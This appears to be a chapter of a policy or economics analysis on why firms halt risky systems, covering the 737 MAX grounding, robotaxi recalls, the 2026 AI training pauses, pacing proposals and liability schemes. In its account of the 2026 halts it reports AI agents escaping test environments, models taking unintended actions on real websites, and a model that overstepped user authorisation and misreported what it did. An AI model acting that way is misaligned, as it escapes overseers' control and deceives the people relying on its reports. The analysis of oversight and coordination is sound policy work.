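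On Wednesday 13 March, Canada's transport minister announced a ban on the aircraft, citing new satellite data that showed a flight path similar to Lion Air's. A few hours later, President Trump announced that the United States would ground it too. The FAA's order cited the refined satellite data and evidence from the wreckage about the plane's configuration just after take-off. Boeing, which had defended the aircraft all week, recommended suspending the worldwide fleet of 371.

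### Did the airlines free-ride?

Grounding the MAX was expensive. The aircraft stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months, and Southwest estimated that the grounding cut its operating income by about $830 million in 2019 alone. Delta, which had no MAX aircraft, could take some of the passengers.

But the premise that most of the protection goes to others fits the MAX groundings poorly. The 346 people who died in the two crashes were on board, as customers or crew of the airline flying the plane. An airline that crashed a MAX after half the world had grounded it would have lost an aircraft, faced enormous claims and frightened away passengers. An airline's share of the harm from an accident is harder to calculate than the 4% a deployer bears in the running example, but it must be much larger.

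Each crash did some harm to other airlines, because it made passengers wary of every airline that flew the same plane. Grounding one airline's aircraft also did not prevent another's from crashing. This part of the problem resembles an accident that discredits a whole industry, but regulators largely solved it by grounding the plane at every airline in their territory at once, so no local rival could gain by continuing to fly it.

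Cost alone does not explain the order in which countries and airlines grounded the plane. If it did, those with the most aircraft would have waited longest. Cayman Airways, which had two, fits that pattern, but China had more than the three American airlines' combined 72 and stopped on the second day. The United States differed in that its own regulator had certified the plane and its largest exporter had built it, so a grounding meant admitting that both might have made a serious mistake.

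The sequence looks more like the cascade among unequal parties that Heal and Kunreuther described. Each new ban made it harder for the remaining regulators to explain why they had not acted, and easier for passengers to refuse to board. But bans can also spread because each regulator suspects that the others know something. The timing doesn't show which effect moved the Americans, because by Wednesday the FAA both had new evidence and was almost completely isolated. The evidence was probably necessary, because the FAA had held out on Tuesday despite its isolation, and Canada changed its mind on the same data.

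In December 2018, between the two crashes, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying because it believed alert pilots could manage until Boeing finished the new software. Airlines and foreign regulators largely relied on Boeing and the FAA, so they made the same mistake. Europe's regulator later insisted on its own review before it let the MAX return to service.

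Displacement helped passengers during the grounding, because most of those who still travelled flew on older aircraft with a much better safety record, including earlier versions of the 737. The hazard of doing the work elsewhere, q′ in the earlier notation, was therefore well below q. An AI provider that halts its newest model but keeps an older, better-understood one running may benefit in the same way.

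### When the provider can fix every unit at once

Car makers can now carry out some recalls by sending software over the internet, which saves owners a trip to the garage but may still let them choose whether to accept the whole fix. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the warnings in Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough, partly because drivers had to opt in to some of the changes and could easily reverse them.

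Robotaxi customers have no such choice, because the company that writes the driving software usually controls the whole fleet. NHTSA lists recalls of automated driving systems by Cruise, Pony.ai, Waymo and Zoox between 2022 and 2025. Zoox, which Amazon owns, paused all driverless operations after one of its empty robotaxis collided with a car in Las Vegas in April 2025. It updated the software and recalled 270 vehicles. Zoox had no individual owners to contact, and the fleet was back on the road within weeks.

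Waymo's recall in December 2025 went less smoothly. Its robotaxis had repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal in Texas. The Austin school district counted about 20 cases that school year. Waymo installed a software update in November, before filing the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. A carmaker could hardly replace faulty airbags before filing a recall. But the district reported further violations after the update. A completion rate of 100% means only that every vehicle has the new software, and if the software doesn't work, every vehicle has the same fault.

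The district had also asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo declined. A provider that controls every unit decides alone whether to halt, and here a halt would have cost Waymo fares while protecting children who were not its passengers. An agreement with rival robotaxi companies would not have helped, because the danger to these children came from Waymo's own cars.

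Waymo could reply that its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, and that many of its passengers would otherwise travel with a human at the wheel. This is the displacement argument again, with some data behind it. But those data cover all kinds of driving, and the district was worried about cars passing stopped school buses at certain times of day. To show that a partial halt would backfire, Waymo would have to compare how often its cars and human drivers do this.

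## What AI companies did voluntarily, and what they promised to do if others did

Waymo declined to stop, but in the second half of 2026 several AI companies voluntarily halted some of their work. They competed closely, and each had to expect its rivals to continue, so these halts test the basic argument more directly than vaccines or airbags do.

### The halts of 2026

After the July hack of Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some research runs and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* calls this pause "narrower than the word implies" because it covered one kind of training on one group of models. OpenAI's hold on its largest planned training run may have mattered more. On 18 August, the company said that restarting the run would depend on evidence from smaller runs, and gave no date. Many other research jobs were still waiting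 to move to more secure systems.

About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused too. Nolan reported that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. It had also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters and, starting in April, moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Nolan described Anthropic as the second leading laboratory to reveal such a pause, so no third had done so by 2 September.

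OpenAI stopped training again that month after its agents escaped a test environment a second time and the upgrades it had made after July proved insufficient, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). Accounts differ on how long the pause lasted. Condon dates the decision to Friday 25 September, while Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives 11 days ending on 1 October, implying a start around 20 September. OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that it had resumed, with internet access barred, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If it restarted on 1 October, a rival that had promised to stop for as long as OpenAI did, and relied on its announcement, would have waited three weeks too long.

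On 28 September OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported. The concerns were whether the model stayed within what users had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out about seven weeks later. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranked it second overall, behind a model from Anthropic. Withholding one version evidently didn't stop OpenAI from competing, though it may have lost the company some sales.

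In October, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

Several large and mid-sized US banks that deploy AI agents also limited what the agents could reach and how long they could keep working, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). One source said banks were also preparing backup plans to keep operating if they had to shut an agent down.

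| When it became public (2026) | What stopped | For how long | Known cost | Did rivals follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's research runs with code execution or internet tools | Some resumed fairly quickly, others were still paused on 18 August | Delays and a review of every job | None known |
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Delay, then extra monitoring | Anthropic also paused, after incidents of its own |
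| About 1 September | Anthropic's training of unreleased models | Several weeks | No figure | No other leading laboratory by 2 September |
| 25–26 September | OpenAI's training of its latest models | About 6 to 11 days | No figure | None known |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Successor out about seven weeks later | Possible lost sales | None known |
| 9 October | Internet access in Anthropic's internal evaluations | Unknown | Probably less realistic tests | OpenAI had already barred it in training |
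| 23 November | Some of the access and running time of US banks' agents | No end date reported | Slower adoption of new models | Several banks took similar steps |

### Do the halts refute the free-riding argument?

Under the basic argument, a deployer will still halt a system when it gains more than it loses by doing so, which can easily be the case for a short halt to repair a fault.

Suppose that the period in the running example is a year, and that one deployer can halve its hazard, from 2% to 1%, by stopping for two weeks to make repairs. It gives up about 0.04 in income but lowers its own expected loss for the year by about 0.17, even if all nine rivals keep running. It therefore stops out of self-interest. By the same arithmetic, it would accept a repair that took up to about ten weeks. Once everyone's losses are counted, it should stay off all year if the repair takes that long.

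The training pauses of 2026 fit this pattern. They lasted weeks and left existing products on sale. Computing power was also scarce. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because customers were using Astra so heavily. A company can perhaps use machines freed from training to serve paying customers, which would make a pause even cheaper.

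The companies also had a lot to lose from another incident, because upcoming share sales could reportedly value each at about a trillion dollars. Nolan describes them as competing to look the more serious about safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a better model.

The decision to withhold the model has a similar explanation. An agent that oversteps its instructions and misreports what it did is a bad product as well as a danger to strangers. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, compared it to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. A carmaker would have reason to hold back such a car even if it didn't care about pedestrians. The banks were guarding their own passwords, records and systems, so each bank got much of the benefit of its own precautions.

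Selfish motives may not explain everything. OpenAI told reporters in August that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the July breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It later said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Companies have an obvious interest in saying such things, but the hold on the largest training run fits the free-riding argument less well than the rest. It had no fixed end, it delayed what might have become OpenAI's best model, and no rival had promised to wait. OpenAI has not published how much it lost by the delay or how much of the danger fell on outsiders, so it is unclear how much the hold counts against the argument.

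The free-riding argument would be clearly refuted if a company that had suffered no incident withdrew a profitable product for months, mainly to protect other people, while its rivals kept selling theirs. None of the halts in the table comes close. OpenAI's second pause also suggests that its first ended too soon, as one would expect if a company counts only its own losses when deciding how long to stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

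### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The best-known promise to pause was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, several months before the pauses described above.

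Anthropic cited a collective action problem as its reason, and it repeats the reasoning in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It says the risk to society depends on all developers. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the displacement argument again, still without supporting figures. Anthropic also concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen".

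Williams and Freund give a second reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

Williams and Freund also point out that the old promise was weaker than many people thought. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second went further, letting it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capability without equivalent ones. The promise was already conditional, and the main change was to the starting point. Under the old rule, Anthropic would start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals' safeguards lagged. Under the new one,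 it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. When nobody can tell what rivals are doing, the old rule keeps the strong safeguards in place and the new one doesn't require them.

They first reacted negatively to the change because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible alarm that might have prompted governments to act, whereas a report in which the company admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead would attract less attention. They feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also argued that if Anthropic believes in the collective action problem, it should push harder for regulation, and that it could have kept more unconditional promises that cost little, such as a minimum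 number of staff for its safety goals.

They viewed the policy more favourably after reading it more closely. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would break or argue its way around. Existing safeguards stayed in place. The company also promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, although it still largely assesses its own work.

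Their doubt about whether Anthropic would pause looks different after the summer, when it did so without any promise requiring it. An amendment in April had made clear that it might. But a rival deciding whether to stop can't rely on a pause that Anthropic is free not to make. What rivals can rely on is in Appendix A of the policy, which contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

| If Anthropic has | It will |
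|---|---|
| A "highly capable" model, finished or imminent, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
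| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

"Highly capable" roughly means a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or one whose contribution to research plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress.

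The first commitment applies when no competitor is close enough to overtake Anthropic, so Anthropic loses little by waiting. The second is a true conditional promise with a strict condition. A single careless competitor with a highly capable model releases Anthropic from it, even if all the others have acted responsibly. In the version of the running example where each deployer would lose 55 in an accident, a deployer already has a selfish reason to halt once five others have, so a promise to halt need not depend on everyone else halting.

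None of the three commitments requires a delay in the situation people worry about most, where several laboratories are about equally advanced and some of them are careless. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover. It also decides for itself whether a scenario applies, and expects to often lack the information to be sure.

### How a conditional promise works

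A deployer that commits to halt only if others do avoids being the only one to stop. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme of this kind in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Evaluators test each developer's models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too. Everyone resumes once adequate safeguards are in place. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement among developers, contracts with one shared auditor or the law.

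Any such promise needs a trigger that everyone can observe. A test score or a confirmed break-in is a better trigger than "unacceptable risk", which each company will judge differently. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a laboratory divides its computing power. An agreement could set a limit on any of these, but rivals would first have to trust the numbers.

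The parties also need some way to check on one another, and secrecy makes this difficult. METR, an outside evaluator, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a sensible worry, since a company shouldn't have to reveal its methods to competitors in order to be checked. But a rival then has to take METR's word for the findings. That could be good enough for a promise to halt, provided that the evaluator sees everything, works at every company and may announce publicly when one of them breaks its promise.

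### How many must take part

A conditional promise also has to specify how many others must join. Suppose the ten deployers in the running example sign a pact that takes effect only if a minimum number halt. Each stands to lose 20 in an accident, and for now nobody takes over the work of those that stop. If exactly the minimum number halt, the results are:

| Number that halt | Chance of an accident | Net result for each that halts | Net result for each that continues |
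|---|---|---|---|
| None (no pact) | 18.3% | – | −2.66 |
| 2 | 14.9% | −2.98 | −1.98 |
| 3 | 13.2% | −2.64 | −1.64 |
| 6 | 7.8% | −1.55 | −0.55 |
| 9 | 2.0% | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | – |

A pact between two deployers leaves both worse off than no pact would. A pact of three is barely worthwhile, and a pact of nine is much better than none, but each of the ten deployers would rather be the one that stays out and keeps earning. All ten may therefore hold out, hoping that the other nine will sign.

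Setting the minimum at ten removes this temptation, because nobody can then refuse and still benefit from the others' restraint. But it also lets any one deployer veto the pact. A deployer that sincerely believes the risk is 0.1% will do so, and one that wants a bribe may too. A lower minimum avoids the veto but loses much of its value if customers move to deployers that are still running their systems.

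Even a pact of all ten needs enforcement, because a member that secretly restarts still earns 0.60.

### Paying deployers to sign

Deployers may also decline to sign a pact because they fear it will fail. If a pact needs all ten deployers to sign, one that expects another to refuse gains nothing by signing. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). In an ordinary assurance contract, as in crowdfunding, backers pay only if enough of them join. In Tabarrok's version, the organiser also pays a bonus to everyone who signed if too few do.

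For example, an organiser might offer the ten deployers a contract that binds them to halt only if all ten sign. If they do, each pays the organiser a fee of $500,000. If they don't, the organiser pays each signer $100,000. In millions of dollars, a single deployer faces these results:

| | All nine others sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **It signs** | −0.50 | −2.56 |
| **It refuses** | −2.66 | −2.66 |

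Signing is better in both columns, so each deployer signs regardless of what it expects the others to do. That is why Tabarrok calls the contract "dominant". All ten then halt, and the organiser collects $5 million and pays no bonuses. If one deployer refuses, the organiser owes the other nine a total of $900,000.

The contract works only if every signature is essential. If nine were enough, a deployer that expected the nine others to sign would get +0.60 by refusing and −0.50 by signing. The organiser also has to know roughly what a halt is worth to each deployer. A laboratory that earns billions in revenue and thinks the danger is low would turn down any small bonus, because it would have to stop if the contract succeeded. Even if the contract got every deployer to sign, somebody would still have to check that all ten systems were off.

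### Proposals to pace the frontier

The heads of the two leading companies have proposed ways to slow down together, though neither proposed a general halt. In the first of his two essays, from September 2026, Amodei wrote that pacing meant giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

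His plan has three steps. First, frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, as some banks do with their supervisors. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and by November the company had begun working with such evaluators. This was sensible to do alone because giving evaluators access burdens a company far less than slowing down or halting, and later promises would be hard to believe without that access. He left slowing down to the second step, which requires coordination across the industry.

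In the second essay, Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and "speed limits" to keep AI from improving itself without control. He still rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

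In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

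Pachocki wanted all laboratories to adopt the same limits and promise not to pass one until their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached a particular milestone.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that took away humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to say the same. They argued that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind, as in the basic model. But as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

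Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed shared measures but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Loss measures a model after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code and solve science problems. A laboratory that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, and the limit would give it an incentive to do so. This is a serious flaw, because both companies had identified their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the summer's incidents.

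| Proposal | What triggers a delay | Who checks | Who else must take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's second commitment in Appendix A | A highly capable model with weaker safeguards than its rivals' | Mostly Anthropic | Every rival with such a model |
| Amodei's essays | Progress faster than agreed limits, which he leaves open | Outside evaluators inside each company | Companies in democratic countries, then other countries |
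| Altman and Brockman | Reaching a capability limit, based partly on perplexity, without enough safeguards | Not stated | Every frontier laboratory |

Neither company has offered the others a complete conditional promise, such as "we will stop at this score if these five laboratories do too, and METR may check". Until one does, it is hard to tell whether each would accept a burdensome agreement or merely wants to be seen asking for one.

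AI companies have cooperated on something smaller than a halt. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity scores while acknowledging that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Within about two weeks, Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve, writing that he was "responding in kind". No contract required this. The companies gave up much less than they would in a halt, but such exchanges give each company some evidence of how the other behaves when it goes first.

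### Is it legal for rivals to slow down together?

Competition law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to release AI models later looks similar. A good motive may not protect such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument because the law doesn't allow an industry to decide for itself that competition is harmful.

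This strictness is justified because companies can also agree to slow down at the public's expense. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled the case.

Companies can share information about faults, develop common tests and lobby for legislation together without agreeing to limit output. In September OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed common measurements and incident reporting, which seem much safer legally than a joint delay. Pachocki's plan for each laboratory to adopt the limits individually may also help, though a court could still infer an agreement from matching promises. A shared auditor doesn't entirely remove this risk either, because competitors can collude through a go-between.

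The surest solution is for a government to require or authorise the delay. But President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. Companies can still ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. If a laboratory cites antitrust law as its reason for not coordinating but has never asked, it may have little desire to coordinate.

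### Would a joint slowdown protect the leaders?

Companies that are ahead have a reason to favor rules that slow everyone. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance group at Oxford, welcomed the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but asked how outside evaluation could work without companies "just capturing regulation for their benefit". Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield went further, saying that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change there is. Both were commenting in the Science Media Centre collection, and both wanted oversight that companies don't control.

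Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman warned against concentrating AI power in a few hands and supported independent auditors and shared standards.

Supporters of pacing can reply that a limit on the most capable models would bind the leading companies first and leave smaller ones free to continue below it. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. Still, some burdens are heavier for small companies. A large company can provide evaluators with desks and staff to answer their questions far more easily than a start-up with thirty employees can.

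A limit's effect on competition depends on whether it restricts capability or the rate of progress. Suppose one laboratory's capability is 10 and another's is 7. A cap at 10 stops the leader while the follower catches up. Limiting both to a gain of 1 a year leaves the leader 3 ahead for as long as the limit lasts. Amodei, whose company was in the lead, wanted limits on the rate of progress and wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". OpenAI, which was behind, proposed caps on capability. Each company proposed the kind of limit that suited its own position, though each may also have had good technical reasons for its choice.

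A leading AI company's support for a rule that slows development is weak evidence that the rule is needed, because the company has its own interest in a slowdown. The slowdown may still be a good idea, since a rule can protect both the public and the company's profits.

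## Making deployers pay for harm to others

Liability can stop a deployer without any agreement among rivals. If the deployer must compensate the people its system harms, their losses become one of its own costs. Let ℓ be the amount a deployer owes when its system causes an accident. It continues only if

b > q(1 − q)ᵏ · (L + ℓ)

In the running example, a deployer that owes ℓ for harm to others expects to lose 0.02 × (20 + ℓ) if it runs its system alone. This is more than the 1 it earns when ℓ is above 30. If the other nine are running, ℓ must be above about 40 to make the deployer stop, because another system might cause the accident anyway. An accident costs everyone else 480, so the deployer would stop even if it owed only a small part of the harm. Full compensation matters when the risk is lower. A deployer that owed all 480 would switch off a lone system whenever the accident risk q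 was above 0.2%, as the public would want.

Under the formula, a deployer pays only if no other system fails in the same period. If two systems fail, each deployer could argue that the accident would have happened even if its own system had worked. Courts generally reject this excuse when each cause was enough by itself to produce the harm. If a deployer owed ℓ every time its own system failed, the threshold with nine other systems running would drop from 40 to about 33.

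### Firms that cannot pay

Suppose that a deployer has only 25 left for claims after bearing its own loss. If it is the only one running the system, it expects to lose 0.02 × (20 + 25) = 0.9, so it still gains 0.1 by continuing. It would make the same choice whether a court awarded 31 or 480.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this problem for accidents in general. In one of its examples, an electricity company with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage, because the company can lose only what it owns. Rich companies can deliberately create the same situation by running a dangerous system through a subsidiary with few assets.

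Shavell discusses several remedies, including compulsory insurance, safety regulation, criminal penalties, letting victims sue a parent company, and requiring a minimum level of assets. If every deployer in the running example had to keep 40 available for claims, and courts awarded full damages, all ten would halt. But the same rule would shut out a deployer that had assets of 25 and earned 15 from a system with a 2% hazard, even though the system is worth running because those earnings exceed its expected total loss of 10. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can exclude firms that ought to operate.

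### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a deployer pays whenever its system causes harm, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that negligence can work better on firms with few assets, because a firm that takes enough care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability care only makes a payment less likely.

But a firm careful enough to avoid liability for negligence doesn't pay for the harm it still causes, so it may continue an activity that does more harm than good, however rich it is. This matters a great deal for halts, because the question is often whether to run a system at all.

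Suppose a deployer running alone can spend 0.6 on safeguards that halve its hazard to 1%. Its best choice depends on the rule and on how much it can pay:

| Rule | Deployer that can pay 25 | Deployer that can pay 480 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Runs without safeguards (+0.10) | Halts (0) |
| Negligence, if safeguards count as enough care | Runs with safeguards (+0.20) | Runs with safeguards (+0.20) |
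| Negligence, if only a halt counts as enough care | Runs without safeguards (+0.10) | Halts (0) |

Even with safeguards, the system has an expected total cost of 5, so a halt would be best for the public. If a court makes halting the standard for avoiding liability, the rich deployer halts. The poor deployer keeps running the system and drops the safeguards because they no longer free it from liability, so the tougher standard makes this deployer more dangerous.

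Shavell's comparison assumes that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money, strict liability can produce more of it than negligence. Firms near insolvency may even take too much care. One reason, given in *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2006), is that victims can't claim money the firm has already spent on precautions. This effect is tiny in the running example, where a deployer that spends 0.6 on safeguards and has a 1% chance of an accident saves only 0.006 in expected payments.

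### Is it negligent to continue when everyone else does?

American courts often use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. When nine other deployers keep running, a halt costs the deployer 1 and spares everyone else an expected loss of about 8. By this test, the deployer is negligent if it continues, even though all its rivals do too.

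Hand had rejected the excuse that everyone else does the same in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey after their captains, who had no working radios, missed the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

An industry's usual practice still counts as evidence, and a jury may doubt that ten companies were all careless. Courts are also more willing to blame a firm for a specific omission, such as leaving a known fault unrepaired, than for being in that business at all. So victims would probably find it easier to argue that a deployer should have stopped its system for two weeks to make repairs than that it should have withdrawn it permanently.

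The weight courts give to industry practice can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. For example, courts might excuse a deployer if the other nine were also running, but charge it the full 480 if the other nine had halted. When all ten run, each nets −2.66, and one that halted alone would net −3.33. When all ten have halted, each nets 0, and one that restarted alone would net −9.0. No deployer gains by switching alone in either case, so both outcomes are stable. If courts ignored industry practice and the deployers could pay, each would halt whatever the others did.

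### When nobody can trace the harm

A deployer may also escape liability because nobody can tell whose system caused the accident. Lawyers and economists sometimes call this the "disappearing defendant" problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan observe in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that earlier research had not distinguished the effects of this problem from those of the judgment-proof problem.

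The difference affects the remedy. A lone deployer that could pay 480 would halt if it thought victims had more than about a 6% chance of tracing the harm to it. If the chance were lower, courts could make up for it by awarding higher damages when victims do trace the harm. Higher damages would have no effect on a deployer that had only 25.

Courts can also make several defendants pay when a victim can't prove which of them caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired in the direction of a third, who could not prove which of them had hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one could show that he hadn't done it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy couldn't identify the manufacturer. The same court allowed claims against the drug's makers in proportion to their market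 shares, but a maker could avoid liability by proving that it could not have made the doses in question. A deployer that had halted its system might similarly avoid liability by showing that the system was off at the time.

Suppose that all the deployers still running split the outsiders' loss of 300 equally, and that each can pay at most 25. A deployer's gain from running, compared with halting, is then:

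| Others running | If only the culprit pays | If all that were running share the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.25 | −3.91 |
| 1 | +0.12 | −0.38 |
| 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

If only the deployer that causes an accident pays for it, all ten keep running their systems. If the deployers still running share the bill, one with nine others running has an 18.3% chance of losing its 25, so it prefers to halt. The last deployer still running has nobody to share with and continues, but the chance of an accident is then only 2%.

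Sharing the bill for harm gives deployers a good reason to halt but only a weak reason to run their systems carefully. If ten deployers were running and could all pay in full, one that halved its own hazard would save 2.5 in expected payments if the culprit paid, but only 0.25 if all ten shared the bill. Sharing also makes careful deployers subsidise careless ones. Where activity logs show whose system did the damage, charging the culprit is fairer and encourages more care.

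Many courts can also impose joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole amount from any one of the responsible parties, who can then try to recover part of it from the others. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a template for a state law that would authorise such liability along the value chain of a frontier AI model. A provider that might have to pay for a customer's accident has a reason to find and cut off customers who use its model dangerously.

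### Shared liability among frontier AI firms

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one firm caused a catastrophe and could not cover the damages, all the other frontier AI firms would pay the rest. The scheme resembles American state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the claims against an insurer that has failed. Each firm's share would reflect how risky it was, judged by factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

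If all ten deployers in the running example belonged to the scheme, each with 25 to pay, outsiders would receive 250 instead of 25 after an accident that cost them 300. The scheme would also give each deployer more reason to worry about the others. When one deployer is running its system and the rest have halted, each of those that halted expects to lose 0.4 from its own share of the harm. The scheme would raise that expected loss to 0.9.

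Friedman thinks this would lead firms to monitor one another, agree on audits and share tools for detecting and restraining dangerous AI behaviour. At present a firm has little reason to develop such tools for others, because rivals can copy them. Firms also know more about the technology than regulators do and can act faster.

The obvious objection is moral hazard, since a firm may take more risks if others will pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to make rivals pay only after the culprit has exhausted its own funds. In the example, the culprit still loses its whole 25, so it has no new reason to be careless. But Friedman hesitates to insist on bankruptcy, because the failing firm might be close to a safety breakthrough, or a less scrupulous company might buy its assets. Alternatives include setting a fixed sum at which rivals start to pay, or treating their payments as a loan. Friedman also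 argues that moral hazard already exists, with the public bearing the losses, and that rivals could do more about it than the public can.

Monitoring also has a free-rider problem. Suppose an audit costing 0.7 would persuade the last rival to stop. Without the scheme, no firm would pay for the audit alone, because it would save that firm only 0.4. With the scheme, it would save the firm 0.9, so the audit would be worth buying, but each firm would rather another bought it. This volunteer's dilemma is probably manageable among a handful of laboratories that can agree to split the cost.

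The scheme may also do little to make a firm halt its own system. If every member pays an equal share whether or not it is running, a lone deployer with 25 still gains 0.1 by continuing. Shares based on riskiness would help only if halting lowered them. Among the measures Friedman suggests, revenue would fall during a halt but parameter count would not. The measures also track size better than carelessness, so a large cautious firm could owe more than a small reckless one.

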